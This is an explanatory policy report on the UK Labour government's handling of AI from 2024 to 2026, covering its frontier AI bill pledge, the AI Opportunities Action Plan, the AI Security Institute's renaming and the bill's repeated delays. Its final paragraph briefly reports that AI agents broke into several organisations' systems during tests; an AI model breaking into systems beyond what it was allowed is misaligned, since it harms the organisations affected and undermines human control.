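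Labour's manifesto set no date for AI regulation, so campaigners for an AI law had no deadline to hold ministers to. Trade unions did have one, because the same manifesto promised to introduce employment legislation within 100 days. The party's costings list items as small as £5 million but include nothing for AI regulation or AISI, although Labour said it would fund unlisted policies from existing budgets.

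Labour's pledge on frontier AI developers appears on page 35 of its manifesto, in a passage on innovation within the chapter on economic growth. Just before it, Labour promises a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators update their rules and approve new products faster. The section on national security discusses cyberattacks and misinformation but not AI. Labour therefore presented the rule for frontier developers as part of modern, pro-business regulation, and did not argue to voters that frontier AI threatened the country.

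### How narrow the pledge was

Under Labour's plans, existing regulators would still oversee most uses of AI, as they did under the Conservatives. The new rules for developers of frontier models would not apply to an employer that buys a recruitment tool or a bank that uses AI to assess loans. Labour said in its manifesto that regulators were "ill-equipped" to deal with new technologies that cut across industries, but it proposed to coordinate them better rather than pass a general AI law.

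The Liberal Democrats wanted a framework covering every sector, and were particularly concerned with how public bodies use AI. Such a framework could help someone whom a government computer system had wrongly refused a benefit, whereas Labour's pledge could not. The Greens went beyond individual rights to AI's effects on artists' work and employees' conditions, and wanted Britain to move closer to Europe. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* observed that the EU's AI Act has a far broader scope than Labour's proposal.

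A framework for all users of AI might still require very little of the few laboratories that could build a dangerous system. Labour's pledge targeted those laboratories, and a short bill on one subject should be easier to draft and pass than a law for the whole economy. Labour's promise was the most relevant of the four for people worried about loss of control, while the Liberal Democrats and the Greens offered more to people worried about bias or their jobs.

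### AI in the election campaign

Labour had promised to regulate AI, but its manifesto mentions the subject on only three of more than 130 pages. AI does not appear in the party's five "missions" or its six "first steps", which include 6,500 new teachers and a crackdown on antisocial behaviour.

The most direct discussion took place in front of the technology industry. City AM's *What's in Labour's tech manifesto?* reported that Kyle's plans for London Tech Week combined tougher AI regulation with easier planning for data centres and more help for start-ups in winning public contracts. AI's effect on the election itself also caused some public anxiety, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that some commentators feared a "deepfake election". A law on frontier developers would deal with only part of this misuse, because people can make convincing fakes with much less powerful models.

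Labour attacked the Conservatives over AI during the campaign, mainly for wasting an economic opportunity. At London Tech Week, Kyle cited a scenario from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, in which widespread use of AI raised productivity by £75 billion by the fifth year. He said it was "staggering" that the government had seen this potential and "simply left it on the table". He also called the government the "most significant barrier" to building infrastructure such as data centres.

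During the Bletchley summit, Kyle had accused Sunak of warning the public about threats to their way of life while doing too little about them. Darren Jones, the shadow chief secretary to the Treasury, had also criticised the Conservatives for relying on overworked and poorly equipped regulators (UKTN, 2024). By June 2024, however, Kyle was telling business that he would regulate a few companies lightly and help the rest to grow.

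Labour won the election on 4 July with a mandate for binding rules but no public agreement on what they should contain. In the King's Speech thirteen days later, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

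## Labour's case for growth and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

By January 2025, six months after the election, Keir Starmer's government had a 50-point plan for using AI to make Britain richer but had not introduced its promised law on developers of frontier AI. In February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Some critics feared that Labour was narrowing its view of the dangers of AI. Ministers replied that the institute's work would continue, and that Britain would also suffer if it failed to use the technology.

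### Why ministers put growth first

Starmer's ministers treated slow growth and poor public services as harms that a government should prevent. British productivity, the amount workers produce in an hour, has grown very slowly since the financial crisis of 2008, which holds down wages and the tax revenue that pays for hospitals and schools. Kyle promised to "close the door on a decade of slow growth and stagnant productivity" in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On this view, too much caution about AI can lead to deaths, and a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed because no radiologist had time to look at the scan suffers as real a harm as one whom a faulty AI system misdiagnoses.

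Ministers also argued that a country without its own AI industry would have little say over the technology. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government, urged Britain to become "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Clifford expected enormous influence to go to the people and countries that decide how AI systems operate, what values they reflect and how safe they are. On this argument, Britain needed companies at the frontier to have a say in those decisions.

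Clifford called investment in AI an "asymmetric bet". If progress slows, Britain will still have useful computers and trained people. If it continues, a country that failed to invest could find that others make the important decisions about science, technology and work. He judged the risks of investing and preparing too little to be much greater than those of doing too much. This is mainly a judgement about money, and it leaves open how to weigh the harm that AI systems themselves might do. Investment could reduce that harm by paying for safety research or increase it by speeding up development.

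The evidence for the size of the economic gain was thin. Clifford wrote that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, a figure from the consultancy Public First's report on Google's impact in Britain. His estimate that AI assistants could save employees up to 20% of their time came from interviews with business leaders. Neither source is a neutral test of AI's effect on productivity.

Even if the gains are as large as Clifford hoped, they are not a reason to oppose a law on frontier developers. Requiring half a dozen companies to report their largest training runs would have little effect on a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays. Kyle told the Munich conference that none of the benefits were possible unless the government could mitigate the risks.

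### The cancelled computing projects

In August 2024, in one of its first decisions on AI, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. Of this, £800 million was for an "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of public computers for AI research. Ministers said the Conservatives had not set aside money for the projects.

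The decision fitted poorly with Kyle's complaint, two months earlier, that the Conservatives had left AI's economic potential "on the table". Clifford's plan did not examine computing needs outside AI, but he wrote that the case for an exascale machine was already well established and urged ministers to resolve the matter as soon as possible. Meanwhile, ministers extended the life of Edinburgh's existing supercomputer, Archer2, to November 2026.

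In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, confirmed £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. This restored almost all of the money Labour had withdrawn from the project about ten months earlier.

### Matt Clifford's plan

Starmer's government commissioned a plan from Clifford within days of winning the election. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, and had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. The plan appeared on 13 January 2025 and had three parts.

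The first part covered AI developers' need for computing power, data, skilled people and helpful regulation. Clifford wanted the government to increase the capacity of the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, open up at least five valuable public datasets and recruit leading researchers the way a top technology company would. The second part was about using AI, especially in public services. He wanted departments to look for promising tools, test them quickly and extend the successful ones across the country. In the third part, he proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in British companies and help them get computing power, data and staff. He compared it to the agencies that directed industrial growth in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s.

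In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers agreed to 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations. They partly agreed to proposals to license a collection of British media for AI training and to use the immigration system to attract graduates of leading foreign universities. Clifford also wanted copyright rules at least as competitive as the EU's for companies that train AI on other people's work. Ministers replied that they had already launched a consultation.

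Safety was a small part of the plan. Clifford recommended that the government continue to fund and expand AISI, and wrote that it was "essential to act quickly" to make clear how the government would regulate frontier models. He thought any such rules should preserve the trust that AISI had built with developers. He also wanted to protect Britain's light approach to regulation. He suggested that if regulators proved too timid, the government could consider a central body with legal power to license trials of AI products that sector rules would otherwise prevent.

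In reply, DSIT renewed the promise of a frontier AI law alongside the government's growth plan. It promised to consult on legislation to protect the country from "critical risks" in the next generation of the most powerful models, and said it intended to make AISI a statutory body.

### What the plan had delivered by mid-2026

In January 2026 the government announced that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. The table gives the main results from DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), with later figures where ministers published them.

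| Project | Public money or target | Position in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI growth zones | £5 million for each zone | Five zones named |
| AI Research Resource | £2 billion; twentyfold growth by 2030 | Isambard-AI running in Bristol; a larger machine ordered for Cambridge |
| National Data Library | Over £100 million | Guidelines published; first call for proposals open |
| AI in the NHS | £21 million for diagnostic tools | AI assisting with a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans |
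| AI skills | 10 million workers trained by 2030 | Over 1 million short courses delivered |
| Sovereign AI | Up to £500 million | Fund launched in April; two direct investments that month |

Britain's AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, according to the UK government's infographic *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). But most of the increase came from Isambard-AI, which Sunak's government had paid for. The target for 2030 is 420 exaflops, twenty times the 2025 figure, so Labour still had nearly all of its own expansion to carry out.

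Growth zones were the most visible part of the plan. A data centre needs land, planning permission and a lot of electricity, and developers can wait years for a grid connection. Inside a zone, the government offers faster planning decisions and help getting power, along with cheaper electricity in Scotland and north-east England. Local councils will keep some of the business taxes. The first zone is at the UK Atomic Energy Authority's headquarters in Culham, Oxfordshire, where officials wanted a data centre starting at 100 megawatts that might grow to 500. The other four are in north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire.

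Ministers linked about £28 billion of investment to the five zones but described it in different ways. In January 2026 they said the zones were "generating" it. In May Baroness Lloyd, who spoke for DSIT in the Lords, said investors had "committed" it, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). In another answer that spring, also published by Parallel Parliament, a minister said only that the zones had "the potential to deliver" it. The last wording seems the most accurate. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* found that the official figures mainly described commitments and forecasts, although developers in Lanarkshire had a £300 million financing package for construction and the south Wales zone had its first announced commercial customer. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported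 no clear sign that the zones had sped up planning.

The total of 38 also measures whether the government did what it had promised, not whether Britain benefited. Feng Li (2026) made this complaint in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, writing that Britain would be leading the world if success meant activity. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) accepted that the money had arrived but asked whether the infrastructure was keeping up. Progress was also uneven. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

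It would be unfair to expect a plan like this to produce a finished data centre or raise national productivity within eighteen months. The NHS scans are the best evidence for the ministers' case because they are already happening, but the number of scans does not measure how many patients received better treatment.

### How the AI Safety Institute changed its name

Kyle announced the new name in Munich on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the change as a way to show the institute's focus on serious risks with "security implications". These included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

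AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and more closely with the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies.

The government also announced that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's list of early tests in 2023 had included bias, disinformation and damage to democracy. Free speech was not on the list, though the last two subjects raise questions about it.

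Kyle nevertheless insisted the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Both men had an obvious interest in presenting the change as small, and Kyle's assurance was hard to reconcile with the decision on bias.

Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the new name was closer to what the public expected of such a body, and that AI systems had clearly become more capable over the previous 18 months in ways that affected national security. DSIT would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

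Kyle's letter also addressed loss of control, which the press release had not mentioned. He cited the warning in Yoshua Bengio's international report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore" these risks. The institute kept this part of its remit, and in October 2025 Baroness Lloyd listed "risks from autonomous systems" among its subjects, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

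### Whether the work changed

| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £65 million a year, as planned in 2023 | £240 million from the 2025 spending review |
| Technical staff | Over 30 at an early stage | Over 100 by January 2026 |
| Main research | Model evaluations, foundational safety, societal resilience | Frontier model testing, foundational safety, societal resilience |
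| Published work | Tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with the American institute | Frontier AI Trends Report; ten peer-reviewed papers at one conference; a study of AI persuasion in *Science* |
| Bias | In the remit | Excluded |

The budget stayed roughly the same. The spending review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four. Spread over three or four years, £240 million comes to between £60 million and £80 million a year, a range that includes the sum planned in 2023.

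Staff numbers grew a great deal, though some of the growth may have come before the renaming, because the earlier figure is from an old, undated description on the AI Security Institute's website. By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

The institute's research is the best evidence of continuity. Clifford described AISI's three fields in January 2025, before the renaming, and DSIT listed nearly the same ones a year later. The tests the institute published with its American counterpart in late 2024 already covered biology, cybersecurity and software, not bias. After the renaming, it continued to study how AI can persuade people, which is an effect on society as well as a security problem. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

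The institute's name changed more than its work on extreme risks did. There is little evidence in AISI's record that Labour had stopped studying loss of control, but those who wanted the state to examine frontier models for discrimination had better grounds for complaint.

A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* welcomed action on criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. He feared that a range of harms to people and society would go unaddressed. The Fairness Innovation Challenge does not fully address his concern, because it funds new remedies rather than having government scientists test the most widely used models. AISI was much less likely to discover bias in those models after February 2025.

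The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to AISI's links with the military. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, believed that Britain was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence, and warned that weaknesses in these systems could threaten national security. That view went further than the announcement, which gave the defence laboratory the job of helping to assess risks. But closer ties to the armed forces and intelligence agencies may require AISI to keep more of its findings secret, which would make its work harder for outsiders to judge.

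Kyle revealed in the same announcement as the new name that the government had agreed with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services, and said he wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. This created another potential conflict, because AISI tested Anthropic's models, among others, and a government that relies on a company to improve its services may be less willing to publicise that company's failures. The announcement contains no evidence that this happened, and AISI could reasonably say that its scientists did not negotiate the deal.

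### Liz Kendall and AI sovereignty

Kyle had presented safety as a condition for growth. Liz Kendall, his successor, went further and argued that growth was a matter of national security. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the Royal United Services Institute on 28 April, Kendall (2026) called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and compared it with the navies, railways and power grids that had made earlier nations strong.

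Kendall said the abilities of AI models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. If that continued, she said, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what took software engineers weeks. She was also worried that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier.

Her answer was "AI sovereignty", which she defined as depending less on others in the areas that mattered most. Britain would become so important to some part of the AI industry that other countries could not do without it. To achieve this, the government would back more British companies and work more closely with other "middle powers", including on standards for the use of AI. Britain would continue to welcome foreign technology and investment, and would not try to build everything itself.

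Sovereign AI, the fund Clifford had proposed, was the main instrument. It had already invested in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and in Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind scientist David Silver. Companies it supports can get free time on public supercomputers and visa decisions within a day. Kendall also promised a plan for AI hardware. Ministers later put its value at £1.1 billion, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. A guaranteed customer can help a young chip company more than a grant, because the company has to convince buyers that an untested product will work.

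The idea of leverage is sound in principle, since a country that makes an essential component can bargain with it, but it is much less certain that Britain can get into that position. Kendall said that 5% of the future market in AI chips would be worth $50 billion to Britain, but that figure estimates the value of the share, not Britain's chance of winning it. Her best example was Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it. Clifford's was DeepMind, which Google owns. The two companies bring jobs and expertise to Britain but do not give ministers control.

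Sovereignty could protect Britain from a foreign supplier that cuts off access or raises its prices, but not from losing control of an AI system, which could happen with a British model as easily as with an American one. Kendall did say that safety and security were a way of "future proofing" the technology and need not slow it down.

Kendall rejected calls to pause AI development as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, according to DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. She argued that the country could either shape AI or be at its mercy, and that retreating from progress would mean retreating from the world. This is a serious objection to Britain stopping alone, but not to binding rules on frontier developers, which her own party had promised and which would not require anyone to stop.

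### The critique from Labour's left

Many on the left thought ministers were following the industry's wishes. In *The UK government and artificial intelligence*, published in the journal *Soundings*, Carl Rowlands (2025) accused the government of tying Britain to American companies that drained its economy. He thought Clifford's plan was mostly about extending the reach of large technology corporations across public services. He pointed to government agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and to the NHS contract held by Palantir, an American data company that first entered British public services under the Conservatives.

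Rowlands doubted that building data centres in Britain would make the country independent. The US government can still demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and that could include data held in Lanarkshire by an American firm. This is a problem for the growth zones, which exist mainly to attract private money, much of it foreign. Clifford had accepted that publicly controlled computing would almost certainly be the smallest part of Britain's supply.

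Frank Hansen criticised the policy in Chartist, the Labour left's magazine, after the party's autumn conference in 2026. He wrote that it was "mainly in tune" with the free-market line of the big technology companies, and blamed advisers close to Starmer. He objected that ministers had abandoned the manifesto promise on AI and left AISI without regulatory powers. Hansen exaggerated that promise, which was narrow, by calling it a "comprehensive AI Bill".

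Trade unions had a more detailed alternative. In September 2026 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, unanimously passed a motion calling for:

- a new national AI plan that would put workers' rights, the environment and public security on an equal footing with growth and national security
- legal protection for public datasets, such as NHS records, against the influence of American technology companies
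- an independent AI regulator able to inspect systems and fine companies that broke workplace laws
- a legal right to collective bargaining before an employer introduces AI.

There is considerable evidence that the industry influenced policy. An entrepreneur wrote the plan, some of its figures came from business, and several companies became the government's partners. This does not show that ministers acted against their own judgement. Rowlands himself thought they were mainly hoping to revive a weak economy, and a government with that aim might well have chosen the same policy without any lobbying. Ministers also took some decisions that lost technology companies customers, such as banning social media for under-16s and outlawing apps that create fake nude images.

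In her speech, Kendall was partly answering the left, although she did not present it that way. She agreed that too few companies controlled AI and that Britain depended on them too much. She wanted to build up British competitors, while Hansen and the TUC wanted legal limits on the dominant companies. Her approach looks slow given the difference in resources. Hansen cited a projection that American companies would have invested $764 billion in AI by 2026, over a thousand times the size of the Sovereign AI fund.

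The government created an AI and Future of Work unit in January 2026, with a panel of experts from business and trade unions. The unit studies how AI affects jobs and advises on new policies. It gives employees no new rights against an employer who introduces AI.

According to Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, while still a junior minister, told MPs that the government relied on AISI's expertise, a growing industry of companies that check AI products, and "robust regulation at the point of use" to keep AI development responsible. Such regulation puts legal duties on the hospital, bank or employer that uses an AI system. Hansen complained that nobody had put such duties on the companies that design the models.

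## Why Labour's frontier AI bill has not appeared

Labour's frontier AI bill would have put legal duties on the companies that design the most powerful models. During the government's first year in office, the plan changed from a short safety law to a law for systems more capable than any yet built, and then to a broad law that would also settle a copyright dispute. By 4 December 2026, ministers had not published a draft of any version or the consultation they had promised.

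### The King's Speech of July 2024

Starmer's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, included more than 35 bills. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the government stopped short of proposing a specific AI law. The government undertook to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) gives the name of a bill in brackets after promises such as stronger employment rights, but not after this one.

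Ministers may have planned to include an AI bill in the speech. Nover wrote in *From Sunak to Starmer* that Starmer had intended to introduce one, but that the government pulled it at the last minute without disclosing a reason. Nover did not name a source.

### The short bill of late 2024

In November 2024 Kyle announced that he would legislate the following year. He told a Financial Times conference that voluntary testing was working but that leading developers needed a legally binding element, according to Tech Monitor. He also assured technology companies that the law would not become a "Christmas tree bill", on which everyone hangs a favourite cause, as Computing reported. It would do two things:

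- make the voluntary agreements between developers and the government legally binding
- turn AISI into an arm's-length body, independent of DSIT.

Companies would have had to provide their models to AISI for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.

Lord Vallance, then science minister, gave a fuller account to the Lords on 21 November, in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). He said the law would build on the promises companies had made at Bletchley and Seoul and focus on systems "that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", and that the government would consult extensively. But in answering a question about mandatory safety testing, he defended the voluntary model as "the correct one".

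Two weeks later Kyle told MPs that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the voluntary framework became law, according to *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024). Such a law could still matter, because a company would no longer be free to withdraw from its commitments. But the Bletchley testing statement was so vague that ministers would have had to add details before a court could enforce it, and companies might well have considered the result stricter.

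It is unclear whether anyone had written the bill. One anonymous senior Labour source told the Guardian that there were still "no hard proposals", while another said a bill had been ready before Christmas, according to Computing's account of the story. Lord Holmes later wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* that the government had been expected to have a draft ready at the end of 2024.

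### How the bill slipped through 2025

On 10 February 2025 Vallance told peers that the government remained committed to legislation and was still refining its proposals. He identified control of frontier models as the area existing regulation did not cover, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Later that month Computing reported that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest.

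By the end of April, Vallance was describing a different target. He promised a consultation "later this year" and said it would concern newer models, including "superintelligence, as it arrives" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When Viscount Camrose, now speaking for the Conservative opposition, asked about the law's scope, Vallance named artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) and "new, cutting-edge AI". Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that ministers would hold the bill back for more advanced technology than people had expected. Vallance had already talked about future systems in November, so the shift was partly one of emphasis. But it made delay easier to defend, because a law for systems that do not yet exist can seem less urgent.

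In June the bill was delayed again. Tech Monitor reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill covering safety and copyright, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech, expected by sources in May 2026. On 25 June Chris Bryant, a junior minister in DSIT, told MPs only that the government would introduce AI proposals as soon as it had them, according to Westminster Brief.

Vallance said on 21 July that the government was preparing the consultation but that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Holmes told him he had hoped to read it over the summer. The government had still not published the consultation when Kendall replaced Kyle in September (City AM, *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*).

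The consultation did not appear that autumn either. On 17 November a minister told the Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). On 3 December Kendall told MPs that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session. The government would instead concentrate on narrower problems, such as protecting children online (Hersey, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, 2025).

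Kendall's answer ruled out a broad law. A short bill on frontier developers would still have counted as "specific legislation", but ministers did not revive that version.

### How copyright became tied to safety

The copyright dispute began separately from the bill. AI companies train models on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In a consultation that closed in February 2025, the government proposed to let companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers objected that this put the burden on owners rather than on AI companies. They wanted companies to ask permission first, pay, and disclose which works they had used. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush supported the campaign.

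Parliament was meanwhile considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about data protection. Ministers had deliberately kept AI and copyright out of it, but peers amended it to stop companies from training AI on copyrighted work without permission or payment. The two Houses sent the text back and forth in a long dispute. The final Act left out the protections the creative industries had sought but set a statutory timetable for further work, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright*.

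Ministers resisted putting copyright rules in the data bill and saw the frontier AI bill as an alternative. "We feel we can use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright," an anonymous government source told the Guardian, as Tech Monitor reported in June 2025. The source said work would begin in earnest once the data bill passed. Kyle promised MPs a cross-party parliamentary group on the subject.

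This made the safety law depend on an unrelated dispute over copyright. AISI can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon without a decision on whether novelists should be paid for the use of their work. But if the same bill dealt with both, ministers could not introduce it until they had a copyright policy. In November 2025 the minister answering for the government told peers it would be "premature" to decide the nature or timing of legislation before the copyright discussions ended. The new group was to hold its first meeting with peers the next day.

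Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had already told a Commons committee in September that ministers had tried to separate the data legislation from AI and copyright. "I don't think that worked", she said, according to The Independent's *Solving AI and copyright issue ‘will not be kicked into long grass’*. She promised not to delay a solution unnecessarily.

### The King's Speech of May 2026 and the Regulating for Growth Bill

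The King opened the next session of Parliament on 13 May 2026, when Starmer's leadership was already in serious trouble. The King's Speech included bills on digital identity, cybercrime and health data but none on AI, and it dropped the earlier promise to "seek" legislation. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) called the absence of an AI bill conspicuous.

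The closest thing to an AI measure was the Regulating for Growth Bill. It would create powers to run "sandboxes" across the whole economy, including for AI products that fall under several regulators. Sandboxes are supervised trials in which a company can test a product in real conditions while a regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. British regulators already run some of these. The medicines regulator has one for AI medical devices, and the nuclear and environmental regulators ran a joint one on AI in the nuclear industry. The bill would also strengthen regulators' existing duty to consider economic growth, according to Lewis Silkin.

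Clifford had suggested something similar in his plan. Such trials could improve safety by revealing faults before a hospital or a bank relied on a product. But they are for companies that want an exemption from a rule, and Britain has no frontier AI law from which a developer could be exempted. The bill would not require a laboratory to report a large training run or give AISI access to a model. It responds to the complaint that regulation slows AI down, rather than to the fear behind the manifesto pledge that the most powerful models had too little regulation.

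Three weeks after the speech, the Labour peer Lord Watson asked in a debate why the government had dropped its promise of binding rules in favour of "targeted regulation at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He attributed that promise to the 2024 King's Speech, but the firm commitment was in Labour's manifesto, and the King's Speech had been more tentative.

### Testing the explanations

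Ministers have publicly said the bill was delayed mainly because the law was difficult to get right and the copyright talks had to finish first. The claim that ministers feared Washington's reaction comes mainly from anonymous Labour sources, as does some of the evidence that they feared losing investment. Outsiders have suggested that Parliament was short of time or that changes of minister interrupted the work. Anonymous sources can be franker than ministers, but they may also be trying to influence a decision, and outsiders cannot check their accounts.

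If fear of the Trump administration held up the bill, the delays should have begun after Trump won the presidency in November 2024. The delay reported in February 2025 fits this well. Trump had been in office for about a month, and his vice-president, JD Vance, had just attacked "excessive regulation" at the Paris summit. Anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were waiting to please the new administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Vallance said publicly only that Britain had to work with both the United States and the EU.

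American pressure may explain the delay of early 2025, but it cannot explain the whole two years. The government had already left the bill out of the July 2024 King's Speech, when Joe Biden was president and had his own reporting rules for developers. In June 2026 Trump set up a federal review of powerful new models before release. Two peers disagreed in a debate that month about whether the American scheme was compulsory. Either way, it should have made a British testing law less provocative to Washington, but ministers still did not bring one forward.

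The copyright explanation has better evidence on the record, because a minister told Parliament that legislation had to wait for the talks. But if it were right, the bill would have moved normally before the data bill fight and moved again once ministers separated the two subjects, and it did neither. Kyle's narrow bill of late 2024 did not include copyright, and it still did not appear. After Kendall abandoned the idea of an overarching bill in December 2025, nothing obliged ministers to settle copyright before legislating on safety.

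A stronger version of this explanation, which no minister appears to have offered publicly, is that ministers expected peers to attach copyright amendments to even the shortest AI safety bill. That would have been a reasonable expectation, since peers had just done this to a bill on a neighbouring subject. It would also have been a good political reason to keep all AI bills away from the Lords, but it does not explain the delay before 2025.

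Lack of parliamentary time is most plausible as an explanation for the bill's absence from the King's Speech in July 2024. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told Nover that limits on the number of bills per department might have been a constraint, and that AI was a lower priority. The speech did include bills on cybersecurity and data. In December 2025, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a LabourList article by a Labour author, also blamed "competing priorities" for the slow progress.

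The parliamentary timetable mattered mostly because ministers chose to use it for other things. The first session lasted almost 22 months, and any shortage of time should have eased when a new one began. In May 2026 ministers found room for a sandbox bill, a digital identity bill and a draft bill on ticket touts. They also did not publish a consultation, which would have taken up no time in either chamber.

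Changes of minister explain at most part of the delay. When Kendall arrived in the autumn of 2025, the consultation did not appear and officials stopped giving even a rough date. But the bill had made little progress before then. Kyle published neither a bill nor a consultation in his 14 months in the job. Vallance, who was in DSIT before and after the reshuffle, could have provided continuity. Burnham closed the department in July 2026, two months after the government had left AI legislation out of the King's Speech, so the closure cannot explain the earlier delay.

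The growth agenda fits more of the dates. If growth was the priority, ministers would prefer laws that help companies try out AI, and would avoid or soften laws that constrain its developers. In July 2024 a technology executive told the Financial Times that ministers probably "didn't want to upset their growth narrative", as Nover reported. Kyle promised companies a law no stricter than the voluntary code. In early 2025 an anonymous Labour source said ministers feared that a bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In April 2025 Vallance said that the proposals had to "incentivise investment and innovation". In May 2026 the government chose a bill that had "growth" in its title.

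Even a government interested only in growth would have had a reason to act sooner. Vallance told peers in November 2024 that companies lacked certainty and that leaders in the field wanted some guidelines. Camrose complained the following February that silence about the bill was "creating real challenges for AI labs and their customers". Either a short law or a clear announcement that there would be no law would have ended the uncertainty. Ministers did neither, perhaps because a law might have upset investors and ruling one out would have meant openly breaking a manifesto promise.

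The remaining explanation is that ministers were unsure what to put in the bill. While the government was drafting it, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warned that there was no consensus on which risks were most pressing, and major uncertainty about how best to evaluate future systems. Similar doubts among ministers would explain why they kept changing the bill's scope. Kyle told companies that the bill would be narrow and MPs that it would be broad, although he may have meant that it would cover few subjects in general terms. In February 2025, Vallance called the subject "very complicated" and "fast-moving", which is consistent with his concern about rushing.

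Doubt about a bill is a poor reason for not consulting, since a consultation would not have committed ministers to one. They could also have built on the possible duties on developers that Sunak's officials set out in February 2024. One anonymous source claimed that a finished bill already existed.

Different explanations seem to fit different periods. Concern for growth and competition from other bills probably kept the AI bill out of Labour's first King's Speech. Washington may have caused the delay in February 2025, though the evidence for that comes from anonymous sources, and copyright became a real obstacle that summer. Throughout, uncertainty about what the bill would contain made it easier for the government to wait. Since Kendall ruled out an overarching bill in December 2025, the absence of a law has looked more like a policy than a delay.

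Ministers could have overcome most of these obstacles if the bill had mattered enough to them. They had a very large majority in the Commons and had pushed the data bill through despite months of resistance in the Lords, but they did not start the process for a frontier AI bill.

### What ministers have said since July 2026

Burnham's ministers have talked about legislation more readily than Kendall did, but always conditionally. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. He said ministers cared about effective safety and were not committed to one way of achieving it. Sunak's government had taken much the same position in February 2024, whereas Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules unconditionally.

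In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress on a government AI bill under the new prime minister. Narayan sounded more determined in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems during tests. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

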